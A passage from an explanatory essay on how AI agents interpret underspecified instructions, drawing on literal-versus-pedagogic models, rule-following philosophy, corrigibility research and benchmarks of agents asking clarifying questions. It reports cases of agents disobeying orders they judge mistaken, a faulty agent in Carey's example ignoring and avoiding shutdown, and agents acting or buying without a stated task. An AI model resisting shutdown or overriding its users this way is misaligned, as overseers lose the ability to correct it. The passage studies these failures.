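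Smitha Milli and Anca Dragan studied this kind of mismatch in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, where a *literal* person simply pursues her goal and a *pedagogic* one also acts so as to teach the robot what the goal is. A literal robot expects a literal person, and a pedagogic robot expects a pedagogic one. The result given earlier, that a mismatch does less harm when the robot is the literal one, is part of a ranking of all four possible pairs that share a payoff, from best to worst, with ties possible:

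1. pedagogic robot, pedagogic person
2. literal robot, pedagogic person
3. literal robot, literal person
4. pedagogic robot, literal person

The proof has three steps. The pedagogic robot is by definition the best response to a pedagogic person, so the first pair does at least as well as the second. The pedagogic person has adapted to the literal robot and does no worse with it than a literal person would, so the second pair does at least as well as the third. The literal robot is the best response to a literal person, so the third pair does at least as well as the fourth.

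This suggests that a pedagogic robot might still be a good choice if people usually teach. Milli and Dragan checked this with existing data on 60 people, who each moved through small grids with three colours of tile. Each colour was either safe or lost the person points, so there were eight possible reward functions, and the robot had to work out the right one from the person's route. Some people earned points only for their own moves. Others knew that a learner would watch them, and the learner's points counted towards their bonus. The literal robot guessed more accurately with both groups. The pedagogic robot should have been much more accurate with the people who were trying to teach, but the literal robot still had a small lead there, which was not statistically significant.

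Part of the explanation is that people differ. The pedagogic model fit better than the literal model for only 70% of the people in the teaching group. When Milli and Dragan simulated that mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. But at 90% the pedagogic robot would still have been more accurate than the literal one, so the real people must also have differed from the model in ways that nobody had identified.

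An obvious remedy is to let the robot allow for both kinds of person. In the log example, this limits how confident the agent can become. Suppose it gives even odds to a literal speaker and to one who has reasoned through endless rounds and would never type "delete the old logs" if she wanted B. The average chance that someone who wants B types it is then 1/4, so the agent gives A a probability of 80% instead of 100%. But when Milli and Dragan gave their robot a mixed model, which predicted people's moves much better, its guesses about the reward were no more accurate. The two results are compatible because Milli and Dragan scored only the robot's single best guess, and in the log example the mixture changes how sure the agent is of A without changing its best guess. An agent that has to decide whether to ask first also needs the right level of confidence.

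They also prove the more surprising result that a model that predicts people's behaviour better can be worse for inferring what they want. Their example, adapted here to deleting logs, has nine past requests. Three users wanted A, of whom two typed "delete the archived logs" and one typed "delete the old logs". Six wanted B, of whom two typed "delete the old logs" and four typed "delete all but today's logs". One model predicts these proportions exactly, with a third of each group typing "delete the old logs". With even starting odds, it gives A and B equal probability when a user types that phrase. A second model has the same starting odds and the right proportion for A, but wrongly predicts that two thirds of the users who want B type the phrase. It gives B a probability of 2/3, which is correct because two of the three people who typed the phrase wanted B. The second model's error cancels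 the error in the starting odds, which should have made B twice as likely as A. So improving one part of an agent's picture of its users can make its judgement worse if another part is wrong.

The literal reader also has a weakness, which Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, call an *inference ceiling*. Suppose the agent initially gives A probability *p* and assumes the user speaks literally. After "delete the old logs", the probability becomes 2p/(1 + p). Even odds give the familiar 2/3, but an agent that starts at 30% ends at only 46% and still prefers B. If only these two phrases are available, a user who wants A then cannot get it. A reader who expects careful wording would move from 30% to 56% and choose A.

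In Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's example, a person and a robot build one of two shapes out of blocks. At a certain stage, the next block has to go on the side for the first shape but can go on the side or on top for the second. If the robot starts out more than two thirds sure of the second shape, it completes that shape whatever the person does. They prove that, in a certain class of such tasks, one round of reasoning about a person who is trying to communicate removes this threshold. They argue that this gives people more control over the result even when the robot's model of them is inaccurate.

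They are right that people can correct an agent only if it is responsive. In the log example, the agent reads the same four words and multiplies the odds on A by 2 if it assumes a literal speaker, and by 3, then 5, then 7 as it goes through more rounds. A larger multiplier gives a careful user more control, but it also gives more weight to wording that a hurried user didn't think about, which is the case Milli and Dragan worry about. Since a user can usually send a second message, the ceiling seems the smaller danger for an agent that works through conversation, at least until the agent does something irreversible.

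### Rules that need rules

A company could give the agent a rule such as "if an instruction is unclear, take the safer reading", but the agent would still have to decide what counts as unclear and what counts as safer. If the company defines the safer reading as the one whose effects someone can reverse, the agent still has to decide whether a deletion counts as reversible when the backup takes a week to restore.

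The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart raised this point about the law in *The Concept of Law* (1961). Lawyers have *canons of construction*, rules for reading statutes that are meant to help with unclear words. Hart observed that canons can reduce uncertainty but never eliminate it, because they are also general rules in general words and so need interpretation too. The reduction matters as much as the uncertainty that remains, since the company's extra rule does settle a good many cases, such as a choice between moving a file and erasing it.

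Unclear words are only part of the difficulty. In Lewis Carroll's dialogue *What the Tortoise said to Achilles* (1895), the Tortoise accepts the premises of a simple proof in geometry but not its conclusion, Z. Achilles asks it to accept another premise, that if the others are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise agrees, has him write this down, and still doesn't accept Z. Achilles then adds the premise that if all the premises so far are true, Z must be true. When the narrator returns some months later, Achilles's notebook holds a thousand and one steps, and the Tortoise expects "several millions more".

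The premises in the notebook are all unambiguous, but the Tortoise does not go from accepting them to drawing the conclusion, and Achilles cannot supply that step by writing down another premise. An agent would have the same problem if it knew the rule "never delete audit records", recognised a file as an audit record, and deleted it anyway. Adding "apply the rule above" to its system prompt would help only if it already applied rules. The philosopher Peter Winch, quoted in Fandom's *What the tortoise said to achilles*, concluded that learning to infer is "learning to do something", and that no set of explicit precepts can fully capture a human activity.

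Wittgenstein stated the problem in its most general form in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* quotes the paradox from section 201, that "no course of action could be determined by a rule", since any course of action fits the rule under some interpretation. If following a rule always required an interpretation, each interpretation would need another, without end.

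Saul Kripke turned this into a sceptical argument in 1982, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out in detail. Imagine someone who has never added numbers as large as 57. Asked for 68 + 57, she answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant "quus", which gives the same results as addition for smaller numbers and 5 for everything else, so she ought to answer 5. All her past sums fit both. She can reply that she learned a general rule and not just a list of sums, but the sceptic can give the words of that rule a deviant reading too. Kripke goes through many other facts about her that might settle the matter and finds them all wanting. (He was presenting the argument as it had struck him when he read Wittgenstein and did not endorse it, according to the encyclopedia's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality*.)

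A similar sceptic could challenge any agent that has learned from examples. Suppose "old logs" has meant the archived logs in every past case. Those cases fit the rule that "old" means "archived", but they also fit the rule that it means "archived" until the company moves to a new server and "from before today" after that.

Kripke suggested, on Wittgenstein's behalf, giving up the search for a fact that fixes what someone means. On this view, a community counts a person as meaning addition if her answers agree with theirs often enough. Critics reply that this still presupposes the kind of fact it tries to do without, because there has to be a fact about whether her answers comply with the community's standard.

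Other philosophers look for the missing fact in people's dispositions, and say that someone means addition if she is disposed to give the sum. But dispositions include bad habits. Suppose Smith always forgets to carry and answers 28 to 19 + 19. If her dispositions determine what she means, then 28 is correct, which is absurd. The same objection applies to AI agents. An agent that reliably takes "old" to mean "everything before today" has a settled disposition, but that doesn't make the reading correct. The standard has to come from what the people it works for mean by the word.

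John McDowell rejects the assumption that starts the regress, namely that understanding a rule always means interpreting it. Alexander Miller develops this into an account on which training in a shared practice lets a person apply a rule she has accepted without further inference. Paul Boghossian objects that the regress returns, because acting on a rule requires an inference from the rule to the case, and inferring is itself a kind of rule-following. Crispin Wright accepts that in the most basic cases nothing really guides us.

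The dispute is still open, but an agent's designers don't have to wait for the outcome. Kripke's argument applies to people as much as to machines. If it showed that an agent cannot soundly judge an instruction, it would also show that an administrator cannot, and that nobody means anything by "delete the old logs", a conclusion Kripke called "insane and intolerable". The regress establishes only that at some point the agent has to apply words without consulting further words, and that how it does so depends on a disposition it brings to the instruction.

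### Instructions about how to read them

Some instructions refer to themselves, which is the most direct form of circularity. One can test each of them by assuming a reading, interpreting the instruction again under that reading, and checking whether the reading still holds.

A user might tell an agent, "do what I mean, not what I say". If the agent follows the letter of its instructions, this sentence directs it to go by her meaning. If it then rereads the sentence for its meaning, it asks what she wanted when she typed it, and the natural answer is that she wanted the agent to go by her meaning. An agent that looked for her meaning from the start reaches this reading immediately. The reading is therefore a fixed point, and both agents reach it. Both are apparently also doing what she *said*, but this doesn't conflict with the instruction, because "not what I say" matters only where her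 words and her meaning differ, and in this sentence they coincide.

"Read this literally" is also stable. An agent that reads literally will keep doing so, and one that looks for the writer's meaning will normally conclude that she wants a literal reading. But an agent that tends to hear irony could take the sentence as a joke about people who read things literally, and so read it loosely. When it rereads the sentence loosely, it still hears a joke, so this reading is as stable as the sensible one. The sentence therefore has at least two fixed points, and which one an agent reaches depends on how it read things before it saw the sentence.

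"Disregard this instruction" is paradoxical if it refers to itself and the agent by default follows every instruction that nothing tells it to disregard. If the instruction is in force, the agent should disregard it. But once the agent disregards it, the agent has no reason left to do so, and the default puts the instruction back in force, and so on without end. The paradox has little practical importance, because the sentence asks for nothing else and the agent can continue its other work. A sensible agent would also suspect that "this instruction" refers to something earlier in the message that the user has changed her mind about.

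### Instructions to accept correction

The circularity matters much more when an instruction is meant to guard against the agent's own mistakes. Suppose a user adds, "If I tell you to stop, stop, even if you think I'm wrong." She wants this to work precisely when the agent has misunderstood her. But an agent that interprets every instruction will interpret this one too, using the same understanding of her that may be mistaken.

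*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) follows Nate Soares and colleagues in calling a system *corrigible* if it "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention". The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes three ways to make an agent corrigible. Designers can adjust its rewards so that it is indifferent to shutdown, build it to act as if shutdown will never happen, or leave it uncertain about what people want, so that it has a reason to learn from them. Only the third method relies on the agent's judgement of what people tell it.

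*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) analyses such an agent. In each round, a human orders a robot to take an action. The robot treats the order as evidence about her preferences, then takes the action it now expects to serve them best, even if she ordered a different one. If its model of her is correct, it does at least as well on average as a robot that always obeys. If she also sometimes makes mistakes, it does strictly better, but only by sometimes disobeying. There is therefore a real case for letting an agent use its judgement.

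The case weakens quickly when the model is wrong. A robot of this kind never follows an order unless some set of preferences in its model would make that order the best one. For example, an agent might assume that each deleted log is worth the same fixed amount to the user, either positive or negative. Under that assumption, deleting all the logs or deleting none is always better than deleting half, so the agent would treat a deliberate order to delete half as a mistake.

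In simulations, Milli and colleagues removed some of the features that the human cared about from the robot's model. The robot then obeyed less than it should have, and could perform worse than a robot that simply followed orders. When they added irrelevant features instead, the robot obeyed more than it would have with the right model, but still outperformed one that simply followed orders. It is therefore better to give an agent too many possible reasons for an order than too few. A user may say "leave the March files" because of a lawsuit, and an agent whose model doesn't include lawsuits cannot learn this from her order. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) describes a similar failure in systems that modify themselves. If such a system loses the ability to represent a concept such as consent, it treats people's corrections about consent as noise.

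Milli and colleagues also proposed a probation period. The robot obeys its first ten orders and checks whether its own method would have led it to follow each order after seeing only that one. They recommend a method that picks the preferences that make the orders most probable. If the robot's model is right, this method should nearly always lead it to follow the order. If it often doesn't, the robot concludes that its model is missing something and keeps obeying. In simulations, this recovered much of the performance lost because of the missing features.

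Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, showed that checking whether an agent correctly predicts its user's orders can fail as a safeguard. To illustrate, suppose the agent's model treats archiving a log file and deleting it as the same action, "remove". During probation, the user orders the agent to archive one file after another. The agent predicts "remove" each time, which is scored as correct, so it passes the check. When it starts to act on its own, it deletes the files. The check cannot detect the error because the agent uses the same faulty categories to describe her orders.

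Carey also worked through a small game with a shutdown option. The human's preferences depend on a number θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A risky action yields 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1, while a safe action always yields 1. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error, which makes the agent believe that the risky action yields 54 when θ is 1. The faulty agent prefers the risky action whatever it learns about θ, and it ignores an order to shut down because it believes shutting down would be a waste. In 5% of all games the error is present and θ is 1, and those games alone lower the human's average result by 2.5. Since she can never get more than 2 from a game, no strategy gives her a positive expected result.

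The agent in this game is uncertain about what the human wants and listens to her, but it still fails. It is uncertain about the value of θ but not about the formula that uses θ.

If the designers hard-code the agent to obey shutdown orders without weighing them, the human can again do well, with an expected result of 0.9. This works only if the agent can't avoid the situation where she can give the order. When Carey added a way to avoid that situation, the faulty agent took it. Compensating the agent for being shut down worked if avoiding the situation slightly reduced its reward, but failed if avoiding it slightly increased the reward. He recommends a small, separate shutdown module whose code people can check thoroughly and which works even if everything else in the agent is wrong. He also recommends that the agent have no incentive to remove the module. He thinks this is feasible but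 did not build such a system.

Eliezer Yudkowsky takes the argument further with what he calls the problem of *fully updated deference*. He argues that uncertainty gives an agent a reason to accept correction only while it still has something to learn. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) presents this as a reply from his organisation, MIRI, to Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley, which has produced much of the work on uncertain agents.

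Suppose, using made-up numbers, that an agent thinks a user has one of three equally likely aims. If it picks one and acts, it scores 10 when it is right and 0 when it is wrong, or about 3.3 on average. If it lets her switch it off and do the job herself, it expects 6, since she knows her aim but works less efficiently. Of these two options, it prefers to be switched off. But it could also watch her until it is sure of her aim and then do the job itself. If the delay lowers the score by 1, it expects 9, so it would rather stay on. Once it has finished watching, it learns nothing from an order to stop. If her real aim is one it never considered, the agent will be just as sure of a wrong one.

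Defenders of uncertain agents reply that if the agent's starting list includes her real aim and the agent learns properly, it will be right about what she wants and will serve her better by carrying on. If the list leaves out her aim, they blame the list, and argue that nearly every approach to alignment suffers when designers get something that basic wrong. Some add that demanding indefinite deference makes no sense, because no rational agent could keep deferring to someone whose wishes it already knew in full. Others think full updating may be so far off that researchers can keep improving the agent's model of people in the meantime.

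The first reply is correct, though incomplete, and it identifies the problem more precisely than the original argument does. But it does little to reassure the user who typed "stop, even if you think I'm wrong", because she wanted protection from a bad starting list, among other things. The hope that full updating is far off is more reassuring, but only if the agent's confidence grows no faster than its knowledge. The examples with repeated rounds and missing features show that an agent can become confident long before it has learned much.

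Better learning also wouldn't close the gap between knowing people's values and acting on them. A forum post, *Am I understanding the problem of fully updated deference correctly?*, calls learning people's true values the "easy step", since even a permanently misaligned agent would have its own reasons to learn them.

So the circle between words and situation is harmless to an agent that weighs the possibilities together and counts each piece of evidence once. The rounds of mutual reasoning do limited damage if the agent stays unsure how carefully the user chose her words. In both cases, further messages from the user can help if the agent's starting assumptions leave room for what she means. But rules about interpretation and orders to accept correction work only on an agent that already tends to apply them as their author would. A user can use that tendency and refine it by explaining what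 "stop" covers, but she can't create it with another message, because the agent would interpret that message using the tendencies it already had. The tendency has to come from the agent's training, though stopping can instead rely on a mechanism that doesn't depend on the agent's interpretation.

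## Whether language models notice what an instruction leaves open

An agent can be good at inferring what users mean and still fail to notice that an instruction leaves something open. If it takes an instruction to mean only the archived logs, and never considers that it could mean everything except today's file, it has no reason to report doubt or ask a question. To notice the gap, it has to consider both readings and recognize that they call for different actions and that nothing else in its context shows which one the user meant.

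An agent can fail at any of these. One that never thinks of B fails at the start, however well it reasons afterwards. If the server holds only archived logs and today's file, A and B lead to the same deletion, and an agent that asks which one the user meant has failed to notice this. If the user complained about the archive a minute ago, an agent that asks has overlooked the complaint, which suggests what the user meant. Asking too many questions can therefore be as much a sign of poor detection as asking too few.

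### How a fluent answer hides the gap

A language model writes its reply one likely token at a time. Given "delete the old logs" and a listing that includes a folder called "archive", the most likely continuation may be a command that empties that folder, and the model can produce it without representing any alternative. Suppose the model would empty the folder in 70 attempts out of 100 and interpret the instruction differently in the other 30. The user sees only one attempt, so she can't tell that others would have differed, and the message "I've deleted the archived logs" sounds as if she had asked for exactly that.

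Training may add to the problem. Developers often train agents to reproduce recorded actions from successful runs. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, point out that a model can learn to predict a recorded purchase by checking the product against the customer's request, or from the pattern that people usually buy once they have chosen a size and colour. Both fit the recording equally well, but only the first gives the model a reason to stop when part of the request is missing.

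A default can be hard to notice in a research report, because the report can be properly sourced and still answer the wrong question. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, tested three "deep research" agents, which search the web over many steps and write long answers. The researchers took questions from three existing benchmarks and removed the scope (such as the period or patient group), replaced technical terms with vague ones, removed stated preferences about the answer, or did all of these at once. A separate model then scored each answer on how well it met the needs expressed in the complete question.

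On the ResearchQA benchmark, removing everything cut the score of GPT-5.4 with search tools from 0.61 to 0.22. Two agents built for research, DR Tulu and Tongyi DeepResearch, fell from 0.79 to 0.29 and from 0.84 to 0.33. But for the two agents whose citations the researchers could check, the share of cited documents that supported the agent's claims did not change significantly.

One question was about inhaling tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, as a mist after tonsil surgery. When the question no longer mentioned the surgery, DR Tulu wrote mainly about bleeding in the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Someone who hadn't seen the original question would have noticed nothing wrong with the answer.

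Wen and colleagues also sorted the responses by whether the agent asked the user for clarification, stated an assumption and went ahead, or showed no sign of recognising the gap. On the ResearchQA questions with everything removed, GPT-5.4 asked in 18% of runs, stated an assumption in 8% and showed no sign in 74%. DR Tulu showed no sign in 87% and Tongyi DeepResearch in 93%, and both asked in about 1% or fewer. The agents did better on the DeepResearch Bench questions, where they showed no sign in 48% (DR Tulu) to 80% (Tongyi DeepResearch) of runs. When only the scope was missing, GPT-5.4 asked in under 2% of runs on ResearchQA and never on the other two benchmarks. A missing scope is easy to overlook, probably because the question still reads as complete.

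The low rates of asking are partly a product of the set-up. Nobody told the agents that a question might be incomplete, and the public version of DR Tulu can't hold a conversation of several turns. But an agent could always have stated an assumption, and most didn't. (The researchers call these responses "unaware", though the label describes only what the agent wrote. A model might register a gap and not mention it.)

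The agents' searches give some idea of what filled the gaps. After the cuts, fewer of the words in their queries came from the user's question, and more came from outside the question, the earlier searches and the documents found so far. The researchers suggest that the agents were falling back on what they had learned in training. On this account, an agent adopts the default in its first few searches, long before it writes anything for the user.

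### Telling complete instructions from incomplete ones

An agent that asks about everything will catch every gap, so a test of detection has to include instructions with nothing missing. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) built such a test from SWE-bench Verified, which contains 500 real problem reports from open-source Python projects. Human reviewers had judged these reports detailed enough to solve, and GPT-4o rewrote each one as a short summary without the crucial details. The researchers gave agents either version at random and recorded whether the agents asked a question within the first three turns. They also varied the prompt, from a neutral one that allowed questions if anything was unclear to one that strongly encouraged questions.

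| Model | Asked about complete reports, neutral prompt | Missed gaps, neutral prompt | Asked about complete reports, strong prompt | Missed gaps, strong prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8% | 44% | 3% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0% | 81% | 36% | 10% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 0% | 97% | 6% | 66% |
| Deepseek-v2 | 30% | 31% | 4% | 94% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46% | 57% | 93% | 6% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

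With the strong prompt, Llama missed only 6% of the gaps, the lowest rate in the table. But it also asked questions about 93% of the complete reports, so its questions gave almost no indication of whether anything was missing. Qwen 3 Coder never asked a question under any prompt. Both models scored about 50% overall, no better than guessing.

Encouragement reduced both kinds of error in Claude Sonnet 4 and raised its accuracy from 74% to 89%. It seems the model could already tell the two versions apart but used that ability only about half the time without the prompt. Stronger encouragement didn't reliably help other models. Claude Sonnet 3.5 did best with a moderate prompt, at 84%, and Deepseek-v2 asked less often the more the prompt encouraged it to ask.

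All six models are now old, so the figures are weak evidence of what current ones can do. But a model's willingness to ask and its ability to detect gaps can still change independently, and a developer who measures only how often an agent asks will confuse the two.

In a separate experiment, Vijayvargiya and colleagues told all the agents that the report left out important details and required them to ask about those details. GPT-4o played the user and had the full report. All six models solved significantly more problems than they did from the summaries alone, by as much as 74% in relative terms. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its success rate on complete reports, and Llama reached 54% of its own. Qwen 3 Coder asked questions only after the researchers added a compulsory stage in which it could do nothing else.

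These gains measure how much answers help an agent after someone else has detected the gap in the instruction. They may also be too high, because the simulated user knew which files needed changing, while a real user who reports a bug often doesn't know where it is. Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved about 60% of the problems where it obtained those file names and 38% of the others.

### Gaps that are easier to miss

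A missing goal might be easier to notice than a missing restriction, since an agent can hardly start without a goal. *AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adapted 48 computer tasks, such as counting lines in a file or setting folder permissions, and wrote seven versions of each. One version was complete, and each of the others left the goal, the context (such as which data source to use) or the restrictions either ambiguous or missing. Five models attempted every version three times in each of four *harnesses*, the programs that manage a model's context and run its tools, making 20,160 runs in all.

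| Version of the task | Completed | Kept to the restrictions | Did both | Asked for clarification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 13.2% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 11.7% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% |
| Restrictions ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 5.8% |
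| Restrictions missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% |

The agents asked most often when the goal was missing and least often when restrictions were missing. This is consistent with agents stopping mainly when they can't think of a next step. A missing restriction doesn't interrupt the work, and the completion rate in the last row is slightly higher than the rate with complete instructions.

The 0% in that row may partly reflect how the tasks were worded and scored. In one task, an agent has to find times for a meeting. The complete version forbids it to open protected profiles and validation files. The version with missing restrictions drops this ban and tells the agent to "use any readiness or validation material that appears useful". Huang and colleagues still scored every run against the original ban, so an agent that followed its instructions would fail. If other tasks have similar wording,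 much of the 95% violation rate reflects obedience to a misleading instruction rather than a failure to notice a gap.

Some of the ambiguous goals have a milder version of the problem. In the file task, the complete request is for a line count, while the ambiguous one is "Pick a suitable summary of the workspace input file." That wording lets the agent choose, so an agent that picks something other than a line count has not obviously misjudged anything.

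The versions with missing goals are the fairest test of whether an agent notices what an instruction leaves open. In the file task, the request names a file and lists some things to leave alone, but never says what to do. An agent can't reasonably guess a line count from that, so asking is clearly the right response. Yet across all 48 tasks, the agents asked in fewer than a third of such runs. Agents that left the task undone hadn't always asked, either. With one pairing of model and harness, 112 of 141 missing-goal runs broke no rule but left the task undone, and the agent had asked for clarification in 55 of those 112.

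How often a model asked depended partly on the harness, the software around it. The same five models ran in all four harnesses. Averaged over the six incomplete versions, they asked in 27% of runs in a harness called NullClaw, compared with 9 to 11% in the other three. Skill with complete instructions was also a poor predictor of performance on incomplete ones. GPT-5.6 Sol and its sibling GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest success rates on complete tasks but came fourth and fifth out of five on the incomplete ones.

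Nobody answered the agents' questions in this study. To estimate how much answers would have helped, the researchers replaced the result of each run that contained a question with the same system's average on the complete task. Success with a missing goal would then rise from 12.5% to 36.6%, but success with missing restrictions would reach only 3.2%, mostly because few agents had asked.

### Acting without any instruction

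While these experiments all left the agent with at least part of an instruction, Liu and colleagues removed the whole task. They used three simulated environments: ALFWorld, where an agent moves objects around a house by typing commands; ScienceWorld, where it carries out simple experiments; and WebShop, an online shop. They took 400 moments from recorded runs when an agent was partway through a task, and replaced the task description with "xxxx". They kept everything else, including the earlier actions, the current scene and the available commands, except the agent's earlier reasoning, which might have mentioned the task. They left out shopping sessions with visible search terms for the same reason.

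The researchers prompted each model to think and then either take an action or ask the user a question. They collected ten responses from each model at every moment. The table gives the share of responses that were ordinary actions. Nearly all the others either asked for the task or couldn't be classified.

| Model | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81.3% | 36.7% | 94.6% |
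| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 72.8% | 41.9% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 88.0% | 92.3% | 92.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.5% | 91.8% | 99.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.5% | 91.6% | 92.1% |

GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in 2026, asked for the task in most ScienceWorld responses but seldom in WebShop. To find out why it sometimes stopped instead of acting, the researchers separated moments when the scene made the next step obvious from moments when the agent still had to choose an object, a place or a procedure. In ALFWorld, for example, the next step is obvious if the agent has just picked up a phone and walked to a closed safe, but not if it has only picked up the phone. GPT-5.6 Sol acted in 99.7% of ALFWorld responses when the next step was obvious and in 28.9% when it wasn't. In ScienceWorld, the figures were 60.2% and 1.8%.

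So the model's behavior differed quite sharply between situations, although none of them gave it a usable task. Whether it acted depended on whether a next step was apparent, even though an apparent next step didn't show what the user wanted. In WebShop, where the obvious next step was to buy the product, the model acted in all 500 responses.

Some models wrote that the task was missing and carried on. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash took 960 ordinary actions in WebShop and acknowledged the missing requirements in 920 of them. Another model judged that all 920 of those actions depended on details the agent didn't have. GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged the problem in fewer than 3% of its actions in each environment, but it typically returned only about a hundred characters of analysis, so the lack of acknowledgment is weak evidence that it hadn't noticed.

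In one case, Qwen3.5-Plus responded to a page for curtains on which the previous action had selected grey. It wrote that nobody had stated the goal, but then assumed that grey was a requirement ("otherwise why click it?") and bought the curtains. Tan and colleagues designed their assistant to avoid this mistake by stopping it from treating its own choices as evidence of what a person wants.

In this experiment, though, the click was better evidence than an agent's own guess would have been. It came from a run where an agent was working on a real task, so the grey option might well have been part of the request. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they removed explicit statements of the task but not every clue to it. An agent that sees a phone in its hand and a safe in front of it has some reason to think the phone belongs in the safe. Opening the safe, unlike buying curtains, is also harmless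 under almost any goal. So some of the actions in the table may be sensible.

A more basic limit is that the experiment measured whether the agent acted, not whether it would have chosen the same action if it had been given the real task. The result shows that GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't need an intelligible instruction to continue, but such an instruction might still have changed what it did.

To see whether an instruction steers an agent, one has to change the instruction and see whether the action changes. The researchers did this with seven smaller open models. They kept the scene the same and swapped in a task for which the recorded action was wrong, such as buying a red item when the recording chose blue. Before any extra training, the models repeated the recorded action in at most 10% of responses. After 800 steps of training on recorded runs, the rate had risen in 20 of the 21 combinations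 of model and environment, to 55% in the worst case. (The low starting figures partly flatter the models, because an unusable response counts as not repeating the action. But the rate also rose in 20 of 21 combinations between steps 20 and 800.)

Over the same training, the models gave less attention to the words of the task and more to the current scene. Attention weights, which a model uses to combine information from different tokens, are only an indirect sign of what influenced a decision, but here they are consistent with the repeated actions. Training a model to restate its task didn't fix the problem. One model that had learned to do this correctly wrote that two phones belonged in the safe and then put the phone in a drawer.

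The researchers found a partial remedy. During training, they also measured how well the model predicted each recorded response when they swapped the real task for a similar but different one. They penalised the model if the swap made less difference to its predictions than it had at the start of training. For Qwen3-8B, this raised average success on unfamiliar kinds of task from 42.5% to 47.6%, and the model repeated unsuitable actions less often.

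GPT-5.6 Sol was not given the swapped-task test, so the evidence for that model supports a narrower conclusion, that an obvious next step can lead it to proceed despite a missing instruction. This still matters for the log example, because once an agent has listed the archive folder and checked its size, deleting the contents is the obvious next step, and the natural time to wonder about B has passed.

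### Artificial gaps and good guesses

A sceptic could object, with some justification, that people don't write "xxxx" and that a competent assistant easily handles the gaps in real requests. Vijayvargiya and colleagues compared their cut-down reports with real ones that reviewers had marked as underspecified, and found that the real ones had more error messages, code and links. GPT-4o had removed such details because it was instructed to write summaries from which a coding agent couldn't solve the problem. The researchers didn't test the naturally vague reports because no verified complete versions exist to compare them with.

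Cuts this severe probably exaggerate the harm a typical gap does. But they should also make the gap easier to notice, so they can't explain why most of the models missed it. A gap would presumably be harder to notice in a real request that lacks one detail but includes plenty of convincing ones.

Wen and colleagues went further to make their gaps realistic. Three junior researchers used DR Tulu for their own work for two weeks and rewrote any question that got an unsatisfactory answer. In 176 of the 203 pairs of first and final questions, the final version added information. The added information was scope in 45% of these pairs, terminology in 37% and preferences in 33%, with some overlap. The team removed the same kinds of detail from the benchmark questions. In two attempts to tell artificial first questions from the human ones, GPT-4o was right 58% and 54% of the time, not far above chance.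 Three people is a small sample, though, and while the pairs show what harmful gaps look like, they don't show how common such gaps are, because they came only from questions that had gone badly.

The other half of the objection is that a good default can be the right answer, and all of these studies except AM-Bench's have clear examples. Given a cut-down report about how a program reads two-digit years, Qwen 3 Coder recalled the relevant internet standards and correctly inferred the missing details. DR Tulu's answer to a question about a drug for moderate-to-severe eczema kept its perfect score when the severity was removed from the question. Removing users' preferences usually had only a small effect on the research agents' scores, and the effect was often not statistically significant.

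In such cases the agent lost nothing by not asking, because the plausible readings led to the same action or one was much more likely than the rest. A low rate of asking is therefore not a fault in itself. A fairer test is whether agents ask more often when a default is more likely to fail.

In a further experiment, Liu and colleagues removed only part of each task description and let agents ask questions from the start. An agent that asked a relevant question received the full task. In ALFWorld, they cut "put a kettle in the shelf" to "kettle shelf", which leaves little doubt about what to do. GPT-5.6 Sol never asked about such tasks and completed 90% of them, compared with 95% for the full versions. In ScienceWorld, they removed the colours from rules such as "red box above 150°C, green box below", leaving "the box" in both cases. The agent could not find out by experimenting which box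 the user meant. GPT-5.6 Sol asked in 21% of these episodes, and its success rate fell from 84% to 52%. When the researchers blocked questions, it fell to 35%.

The model thus asked more questions where it couldn't rely on a default, which is evidence that it noticed some gaps, and its questions helped. But it didn't ask about most of the harmful gaps. Of the 62 episodes that it completed with the full description but failed with the damaged one, 59 contained no question. In WebShop, where the damaged requests gave two conflicting values for the same feature, such as two sizes for one item, it never asked.

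## How a system should choose between asking, checking and assuming

An agent that notices a gap in an instruction still has to decide what to do about it. Suppose a user types "delete the old logs", and the agent thinks there is a 70% chance she means everything except today's file and a 30% chance she means only the archived logs. It can ask her, which takes up her time, or act on the more likely reading and accept a 30% chance of being wrong.

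Decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, offers a simple rule. Let *p* be the probability that the agent's favoured reading is right, *L* the cost of acting on that reading when it is wrong, and *c* the cost of a question. Going ahead costs (1 − p) × L on average, so the agent should ask when:

(1 − p) × L > c

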